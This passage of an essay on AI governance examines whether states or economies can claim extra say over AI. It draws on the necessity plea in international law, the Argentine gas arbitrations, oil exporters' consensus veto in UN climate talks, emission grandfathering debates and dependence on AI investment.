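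The standard statement of the necessity rule is Article 25 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and spilled oil that threatened the coast. When other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. The Commission's classic example of the plea being abused is Germany's claim that necessity justified occupying Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914.

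To prevent such abuse, Article 25 sets four conditions, and a state has to meet all of them:

1. Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
2. Doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
3. The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
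4. The state has not contributed to the situation.

Under the first condition, the plea fails if there is another lawful way to deal with the peril, even one that costs more or depends on help from other states. The state must also show that the peril is real, though it doesn't need complete scientific certainty.

The fourth condition, read literally, would defeat almost every plea, because a government's own decisions play some part in most emergencies. The Commission's commentary therefore requires the state's contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", but it doesn't explain how to measure that.

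Even a successful plea suspends a state's duty only until the emergency ends, and the state may owe compensation for the losses it caused in the meantime. The Commission warns that without compensation, a state could protect its own interests at an innocent country's expense.

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). But an international court had already accepted the conditions for necessity in 1997, in a dispute about dams.

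### The Danube dams

In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a reservoir, a dam, a bypass canal and power plants on the Danube, according to Quimbee's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*. Hungary suspended its work in 1989, amid growing public opposition, and announced in 1992 that it was ending the treaty. It argued that the environmental danger had created a state of "ecological necessity". Czechoslovakia then split up, and Slovakia took over its side of the dispute.

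In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice confirmed that necessity can excuse a breach but rejected Hungary's plea. The judges doubted that abandoning the project was Hungary's only option, given the work already done, the money spent and the chance of fixing any problems in other ways. They also held that Hungary, which had agreed to build the dams it feared, had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation it complained of.

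This is less harsh than it can seem. A government that discovers its own project is dangerous ought to be able to stop, as Hungary was trying to do, and losing the excuse didn't force Hungary to finish the dams whatever the danger. It could have negotiated changes with its partner or compensated it, and Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded.

The judges also said that a distant peril can count as imminent if the evidence at the time shows that it is certain and inevitable. A danger that might take decades to arrive can therefore qualify, but a mere possibility isn't enough.

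### One crisis, two answers

Argentina had attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising to calculate gas tariffs in dollars and adjust them in line with American prices. Then its economy collapsed. ICSID's *Decision on Liability* (2006), from the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, describes the crisis. In the last quarter of 2001, the central bank lost $11 billion, or 40% of its liquid reserves. On 1 December, the government limited people's bank withdrawals to 1,000 pesos a month. Unemployment reached almost 25%, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food. Dozens of people died in riots and looting, and the president resigned on 20 December.

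In January 2002, an emergency law ended the dollar tariffs, and the government froze gas prices. CMS and LG&E, two American investors in Argentine gas companies, brought separate claims under the same US–Argentina investment treaty. Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases, and the tribunals reached different conclusions.

| | CMS tribunal, 2005 | LG&E tribunal, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How bad was the crisis? | Severe, but not a total economic and social collapse | It threatened the total collapse of the government and the state |
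| Did Argentina contribute? | Yes, substantially | The investors had not proved that it did |
| Did Argentina have an excuse? | No | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 |
| Who bore the investors' losses? | Argentina | The investors, for those nearly 17 months |

The CMS tribunal accepted that the crisis had both domestic and foreign causes, as it thought most such crises do in a global economy. It blamed no single administration, but traced the problem to a crisis in the 1980s and government policies in the 1990s, and decided that these policies and their shortcomings had contributed significantly. The tribunal found that foreign shocks had made matters worse but did not excuse Argentina. It awarded CMS $133.2 million.

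The LG&E tribunal found "no serious evidence in the record" that Argentina had contributed to the emergency, and credited the government with trying to slow the crisis by every available means. Argentina still had to pay for breaches outside the 17-month emergency, and IAReporter's *Looking Back* puts the eventual amount at more than $50 million.

### Why the tribunals disagreed

One difference was the burden of proof. The LG&E tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the emergency, while the CMS tribunal reviewed the circumstances and made its own finding. If the evidence about a state's contribution is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses.

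It seems to me that the state should have to prove it did not contribute to the emergency. A government knows far more than a foreign gas investor about why it borrowed, spent and fixed its exchange rate as it did, and it is asking for an exception to a promise it made. The difficulty of proving that it did not contribute supports the LG&E tribunal's approach, but the reasons for putting the burden on the state seem to me stronger.

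The tribunals may also have meant different things by "contributed". The LG&E tribunal wrote that a state loses the excuse if it is at fault, whereas the CMS tribunal asked how much the government's policies had helped to cause the crisis. If a government borrowed a sensible amount and foreign lenders then panicked, its borrowing would have helped to cause the crisis even though the government was not at fault. A government's efforts to end a crisis do not change whether it helped to cause it.

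Dividing responsibility for a crisis between foreign shocks and bad policies would be difficult even with perfect evidence. Suppose a crisis becomes an emergency when its severity reaches 80. The shocks alone would bring it to 60 and the policies alone to 30, but together they bring it to 100 because each makes the other worse. The government can truthfully say that there would have been no emergency without the shocks, and its critics can say the same of the policies. There is also no single correct figure for the policies' share, because they add 40 if we count the shocks first but only 30 if we count the policies first.

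If the shocks alone would have brought the severity to 90 and the policies added only 10, the emergency would have happened anyway, and the government's contribution would look incidental. A tribunal has to decide which of these cases it is dealing with, but it can't observe what would have happened under better policies in the 1990s.

Later decisions criticised the CMS award on another ground. The investment treaty had its own exception for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests, which did not mention whether the state had contributed to the emergency. In 2007, a review committee found that the CMS tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by confusing this exception with the stricter conditions of Article 25, according to the American Society of International Law. But CMS kept its award because such committees can't correct errors of law, even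 when they recognise them, as IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011) explains. The LG&E tribunal had relied mainly on the treaty's exception and used Article 25 only as support.

Two other American companies, Sempra and Enron, had also won awards of more than $100 million each against Argentina. Review committees annulled both awards, which added to the uncertainty about necessity, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The committee in Sempra's case objected that the tribunal had failed to apply the treaty's exception at all.

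In the subtitle of *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, Reinisch (2006) asks whether the split between the CMS and LG&E tribunals was unnecessary. Part of it probably was, since a clearer distinction between the treaty's exception and the general plea would have removed one source of confusion. But the tribunals would still have had to decide whether Argentina had contributed too much to its own emergency to use the general plea. The awards therefore provide little evidence of where that threshold lies and better evidence of how hard it is to apply.

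### Pleading an AI race

A state that builds AI faster than others would like has not necessarily broken any obligation, so it may have nothing to excuse. But suppose it has signed a treaty limiting the size of training runs, and then exceeds the limit because it fears that a rival is about to overtake it. The rival has kept to the treaty and is making faster progress within the limit. If the rival had broken the treaty first, the state might have other lawful responses, such as suspending the treaty.

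The state's plea would probably fail whether or not it had helped start the race. It would have to show that the danger from its rival was real and that it had no other lawful option, such as stronger cyber defences or talks about a lower limit. If its larger training run exposed everyone to a risk of death, the run would also threaten an essential interest of the international community. A treaty written to restrain a race might also rule out the plea, as some treaties on the conduct of war do, because rivalry is the situation it exists to control.

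The state also could not use Article 25 to justify bombing its rival's data centres, because a plea of necessity cannot excuse aggression and the Commission left the use of force to other rules.

If the state met the other conditions, its own part in the race would still matter. In the earlier example of the security dilemma, China would build 5 units of AI capability if America built none, but builds 10 because America builds 10. Suppose Chinese systems become a grave peril at 8 units. Without the American programme, China would stop at 5 and there would be no emergency, so America's contribution is substantial.

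If the peril begins at 4 units instead, America would have faced an emergency anyway, but its own programme still doubled the Chinese capability it fears. The commentary doesn't specify whether the test is if the emergency would have happened without the state's conduct or how much worse that conduct made it. I think doubling the capability is too much to call incidental, though America could reply that it was already in danger and had to respond. A reasonable response to a real threat might not count as a fault under the LG&E tribunal's approach, but it could still count as a contribution under the CMS tribunal's.

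Private companies do most AI development, which makes it harder to separate a government's contribution to the race from theirs. A government that subsidises them and restricts its rival's access to chips has clearly helped shape the race. One that only fails to regulate them has a better argument, but inaction may not be a complete defence, since Hungary could not rely on a necessity it had helped to bring about "by act or omission".

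### From an excuse to a vote

None of these rules determines whether a state has a vote on AI. The analogy depends on comparing what an excuse would allow a state to do with what an extra vote would allow.

Necessity excuses a state only temporarily, others can review the claim, and the state may still owe compensation. An extra vote on AI could let a state impose risks on other countries for as long as it held the vote, without compensating them. If a state can't use an emergency it helped create even as a temporary excuse, it would be odd for the same emergency to earn it lasting power over everyone else.

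The analogy supports refusing a state extra votes for a danger it helped to create, but it does not justify taking away the state's ordinary vote. Refusing an excuse holds a state responsible for what it has done, while taking away its vote would shut its people out of decisions about their own future. Most Argentines who lost access to their savings had not designed the country's economic policy, and most Americans and Chinese did not choose an AI race. Like the staff of a developer that borrowed recklessly, they should keep their ordinary say.

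Under Article 25, a state that contributed substantially to an emergency cannot plead necessity at all. A voting rule could be less strict and discount only the part of a state's exposure that the state itself created.

But someone would have to work out how large that part was, and each government would blame the other. Under Article 25, a state can't be the sole judge of its own necessity, and the same should apply to its exposure. To check its claim, outsiders would need intelligence reports and military plans, which they are unlikely to get. A state that wants extra votes should therefore have to prove how much of the danger it did not create. If it keeps the evidence secret, other countries should not lose power because they couldn't disprove its claim.

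## Economic dependence: fossil fuel exporters and economies that rely on AI spending

A government can also claim a greater say over AI because its economy has come to depend on AI spending. Oil exporters have made a similar argument about climate policy for more than thirty years. They fear that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would ruin them. Other countries have promised to take this into account, and the exporters can also hold up decisions.

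The promise appears in the United Nations (1992) climate convention, the treaty under which governments hold yearly climate conferences. Article 4.8 requires governments to give "full consideration" to the funding, insurance and technology that developing countries need because of climate change or measures against it. The convention's secretariat, UNFCCC, publishes the article's list of nine kinds of country that deserve special attention. The list begins with small island countries, some of which could disappear under the sea. It also includes countries that could lose their oil sales, because item (h) covers economies that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels or on consuming them.

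Article 4.10 adds that governments must consider the situation of countries, particularly developing ones, whose economies are vulnerable to climate measures. The phrase "serious difficulties in switching to alternatives" applies to countries that use fossil fuels, not to those that depend on exporting them, so a rich exporter with plenty of alternatives still qualifies. The convention also treats Saudi Arabia as a developing country.

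Neither article gives anyone a vote. A government could consider Iraq's situation fully, help pay for new industries there, and still support a rapid end to oil.

### From consideration to a veto

The exporters' power comes from a dispute about voting rules. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) explains that the draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote when countries failed to reach consensus. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected before the first conference, in Berlin in 1995. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them and openly passed them notes during meetings. Rich countries wanted a veto too, and the United States and France insisted on consensus for decisions about money.

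The countries never agreed on a voting rule. According to the UNFCCC, the Berlin conference decided to apply all the draft rules except the one on voting, and later conferences have done the same, so consensus is the default. The exporters also asked for a reserved seat on the conference's influential steering committee, like the one small islands have because they are vulnerable. They got it through an informal understanding that one of the regional groups, usually Asia, would always include a country dependent on fossil fuels.

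Every country can block a decision, but a veto is more useful to countries that are content with the status quo. Suppose one country wants no phase-out of fossil fuels and the rest want a fast one. The first country can refuse any deal it dislikes, since it loses little if the talks collapse. If the others refuse a weak deal, they get no deal at all.

At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any explicit reference to phasing out fossil fuels, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The final draft of the main agreement, the Antalya Pact, did not mention fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, the Marshall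 Islands, Panama and others then refused to accept the pact, so it has no standing.

The exporters did not cast the final veto at COP31, and people disagree about how much they were to blame for the deadlock. Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels taken from earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, put most of the blame on the EU for threatening to walk out (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

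The exporters' part in other decisions is clearer. Countries also failed to agree on a programme for cutting emissions, and an Indian think tank said that Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to the draft (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026). A year earlier in Brazil, more than 80 countries pressed for stronger action on fossil fuels. The final text left it out because all 194 participants had to agree (Bardsley, *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment*, 2025).

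The veto is not absolute. The chair overruled Bolivia in 2010, and a different chair ignored Russia's request to speak in 2012. Three quarters of the countries could also amend the convention to add a voting rule, but too few governments supported this when Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed it in 2011.

The Saudi negotiator at Antalya argued that rich industrial countries should bear the main responsibility because Arab countries had produced less than 2% of historical emissions. That is a reasonable argument about who should pay, although the figure presumably leaves out oil that Arab countries sold and others burned. But the argument doesn't justify giving oil sellers a say in how fast other countries stop burning oil.

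### Help with the transition

Suppose a rapid phase-out would cost an exporter $10 billion a year, and each year of delay would cause $100 billion of damage elsewhere. Other countries could pay the exporter its full $10 billion and still be $90 billion better off than if they accepted the delay. Delay would be cheaper only if it caused less than $10 billion of damage a year.

The exporter may doubt that the money will come, and the talks in Antalya gave it some reason to. Governments had agreed in Brazil to set up a mechanism to help workers and communities through the transition. In Antalya they could not agree on its structure or funding and left both to the next conference, according to allAfrica's *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge From COP31*. A forum on the side effects of climate measures, the subject of Article 4.10, also ended without consensus. The Adaptation Fund,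 which helps poor countries cope with climate damage, received pledges of about $50 million towards a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

A poor exporter can therefore say that its veto is its only security. It would need the veto less if other countries put the money in a fund before the phase-out began and gave the recipients votes on how to spend it. The Adaptation Fund already works a little like this, since developing countries will keep a majority on its new 17-member board. Votes on such a fund would let an exporter protect its people without controlling how fast the rest of the world cuts emissions.

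Rich exporters have a much weaker claim to help than poor ones. Norway sells a great deal of oil and gas, but it has saved well over a trillion dollars and was among the countries that rejected the Antalya Pact because it left out fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia's economy is less diversified, but the country has had decades of warnings and oil income to help it prepare. A poor country that depends on oil to pay its teachers, and can't borrow cheaply to build other industries, has had far less choice. On Cohen's view of disadvantage, it can claim help to develop other sources of income, whereas a rich exporter that chose not to prepare has to bear more of its own losses.

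### Emission rights for past emitters

Some people argue that countries that depend on fossil fuels should have a larger right to keep using them. Under a policy called grandfathering, countries that emitted more in the past receive a larger share of permitted future emissions. This doesn't give those countries a say over how fast total emissions fall. If the world allows 10 billion tonnes of emissions next year, grandfathering affects how countries divide that total, but someone else can decide to lower it to 8 billion.

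The philosopher Simon Caney thinks grandfathering "seems perverse" because it appears to reward rich polluters at the expense of poor people who did little to cause the problem. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Bovens (2011) quotes Caney's remark that he knew of no philosopher who defended grandfathering, and then offers a defense of it.

Bovens starts from John Locke's view that people could acquire common land by working it if they left "enough and as good" for others and wasted nothing. Bovens treats the atmosphere's ability to absorb greenhouse gases as a similar common resource. The first steam engine harmed nobody on the Pacific islands of Tuvalu, so its owner took nothing that others needed. At some point total emissions became harmful, and later increases no longer met Locke's condition. But Bovens argues that countries should get some credit for what they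 invested before then.

Bovens compares this with boats on a lake. People add boats freely until any more would spoil the lake for everyone, and the authorities then license the existing boats and make newcomers buy a licence from an owner. That seems fair enough, since someone without a boat can find another hobby. But if governments had frozen emissions in the same way, poor countries could not have industrialised and might have stayed in dire poverty. He thinks it would border on "moral madness" to fix American emissions per person at a hundred times India's for ever.

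He therefore wants investment to be considered alongside other concerns, such as helping poor countries develop, reducing waste, and making rich countries answer for what they emitted after emissions became harmful. Emission rights would start unequal and gradually converge.

Critics attack the first step. The economist Eric Neumayer pointed out that even Nozick lets people appropriate something only if this doesn't make others worse off, and global warming clearly does. Bovens can reply that he gives credit only for the harmless early emissions. This saves the argument, but it then covers little of what rich countries emit today, and nobody knows exactly when the harmless period ended. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) also rejects Bovens's Lockean justification.

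Knight (2013) argues in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, without relying on property, that people who are used to high emissions suffer more when they have to come down to a given level. Suppose two equally rich countries emit 10 tonnes and 5 tonnes per person, and the two figures must fall to a total of 10. Under equal rights, the first would have to cut 5 tonnes and the second nothing. Knight suggests allowing the first 6 tonnes and the second 4, so that they cut 4 tonnes and 1 tonne.

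This makes sense if each further cut hurts more than the last. For example, if the pain of a cut is its size squared, equal rights cause 25 units of pain in total, and Knight's division causes 17.

Knight says that poor countries should get the emissions they need for development before rich ones divide the rest, which answers much of Caney's objection. His argument mainly affects how countries like Australia and Germany share the burden. In 2009 they had similar incomes, but Australians emitted 18.2 tonnes per person and Germans 9. If both had to cut to 6 tonnes, Australia would have to reduce its emissions by 67% and Germany by 33%. If Australia were allowed 8 tonnes and Germany 4, each would have to cut by about 56%.

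The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that people can't claim compensation for losing a privilege they should have recognised as illegitimate. Men who benefited from discrimination at work, for instance, can't demand payment from women when it ends. Knight agrees, but says that men who lose more than other men could still receive help from those who lose less. He adds that individuals rarely chose their dependence on emissions. Many grew up in places where they need a car to get to work, and few are responsible for their government's policies.

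That is a good reason to help the commuter, but a weaker reason to help his government, which built the roads and could have built railways. Grandfathering also gives governments that expect it an incentive to emit more beforehand. If the two countries in Knight's example shared the 10 tonnes strictly in proportion to past emissions, the first would get 6.7. By burning another 5 tonnes before the count, it could raise its share to 7.5. Using a baseline year that has already passed would remove this incentive.

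### How far growth and savings depend on AI

Dependence on AI spending is much newer than dependence on oil. The $725 billion that four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026 equals a little over 2% of annual US GDP, though part of it goes to things other than AI or to other countries.

The effect on growth can look much larger. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries.

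Suppose an economy produces 100 and AI spending is 1. The next year the economy produces 102 and AI spending is 2. AI spending is then about 2% of the economy but half of its growth. If it stays at 2 the year after, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1, it takes away about a percentage point. To keep growing at the same rate, the economy needs AI spending to keep rising or another source of growth to replace it. Imports make the dependence smaller than it looks, because buying a chip from Taiwan adds nothing directly to American output.

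Savings are exposed too. In late 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies whose shares many pension savers hold through funds. If those seven lost half their value and nothing else changed, a saver with $90,000 in a fund tracking the index would lose about $15,000. Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as bad as the one after the dot-com boom could cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She was warning about a possible crash in share prices and was not forecasting the effects of a pause in AI training.

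### The dispute over a government backstop

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance AI infrastructure. After an outcry, she wrote that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

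David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Later that month he cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for half of American growth, and warned that "a reversal would risk recession."

The two statements are consistent, because the economy may have little trouble losing one AI company but still suffer if all AI companies cut back together. But a warning about the whole industry could justify protecting it even if no single company deserves protection.

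A government loan guarantee would make the dependence worse. Suppose lenders would charge 9% on a risky $100 billion loan for data centres, but only 5% if the government guaranteed repayment. The borrower would save $4 billion a year, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the borrower defaulted. The government would then have a financial reason not to halt AI development for safety, because a halt could leave it owing up to $100 billion, a loss that lenders would otherwise have borne.

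Friar's retraction therefore matters, but it doesn't rule out a government rescue in a crisis. In 2008, governments rescued banks they had never formally promised to rescue. Lenders who expect the same treatment for AI companies may already be charging them too little interest.

### Who chose to depend on AI

Investors who bought AI shares for the returns chose their exposure to AI, and so did lenders and the companies that borrowed from them. Governments also chose much of theirs by encouraging data centres and blocking or delaying rules that might have slowed them. A treasury that relies on taxes from AI could have planned for the boom to end.

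Workers and pension savers mostly became dependent through other people's choices. An electrician may have moved to a town because a data centre offered the only steady work there, and his children's school may depend on the data centre's taxes. Although he chose the job, he did not decide that the whole local economy would rely on one industry.

A pension saver can become more exposed to AI without doing anything. Suppose shares in AI companies make up $20 of every $100 in her fund. If those shares double in price and everything else stays the same, they make up $40 of $120, so her exposure has risen from a fifth to a third. She could perhaps switch funds, but many people stay in the one their employer picked, and few have the time or knowledge to choose a better one.

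AI investors also gain little from Bovens's test, which counts only investments made before the activity began to harm others. Much of the money for data centres came after developers had warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If training these systems already exposed other people to a serious risk, the investment was never harmless in the way the first steam engine was.

### Time, money or votes

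Dependence can justify a slower transition if the delay does little damage. Suppose workers would lose 10 units of welfare if all AI spending ended abruptly, but only 4 if it were wound down over two years. If training dangerous systems during those two years would add 30 units of expected harm to other people, sparing workers a loss of 6 units is a poor reason to wait.

But a legislature could immediately halt the training of more dangerous systems while letting builders finish data centres and companies keep selling their existing models. The electrician would still get his two years. The new data centres might make it easier to resume training later or to break the rules in secret, so inspectors would have to monitor how companies used them. Some investment would also collapse, because investors are paying for systems that companies have not yet built, so this approach can soften a downturn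 but not prevent one.

Compensation can help with the rest. If a halt put a million people out of work and the government paid each of them $60,000 a year for two years, the total cost would be $120 billion, about a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. A 5% levy on spending at that rate would raise the money in a little over three years. It would also make those who created most of the dependence pay for it. Knight would similarly have the men who lost less help those who lost more. If the boom never ended, the government could return the money or spend it on something else.

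Pension savers should not get back everything they lose. If the government promised to restore the full value of AI shares, pension funds would have a reason to buy more of them, and the richest savers would receive the most. The government could instead protect the basic income of retired people, who have little time to make up a loss. A 30-year-old worker usually has decades to do so and can buy shares more cheaply after a crash.

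A recession still matters, because people lose homes and marriages as well as money. Those who did not choose their exposure can fairly expect a vote to reflect it. They should also have seats on the body that runs any transition fund, because they know what help they need and will have to live with the result.

A developer can't use the stakes of people who depend on AI spending to claim extra votes for itself. The electrician wants to keep his job, but the next system might kill him, and he might accept two years of retraining to avoid that. The developer therefore has no grounds to assume he would vote its way. If its workers and shareholders would rather take the risk, they can say so with their own votes. Those would still be counted alongside the votes of people in other countries, who might also suffer from an American recession but never shared in the boom.
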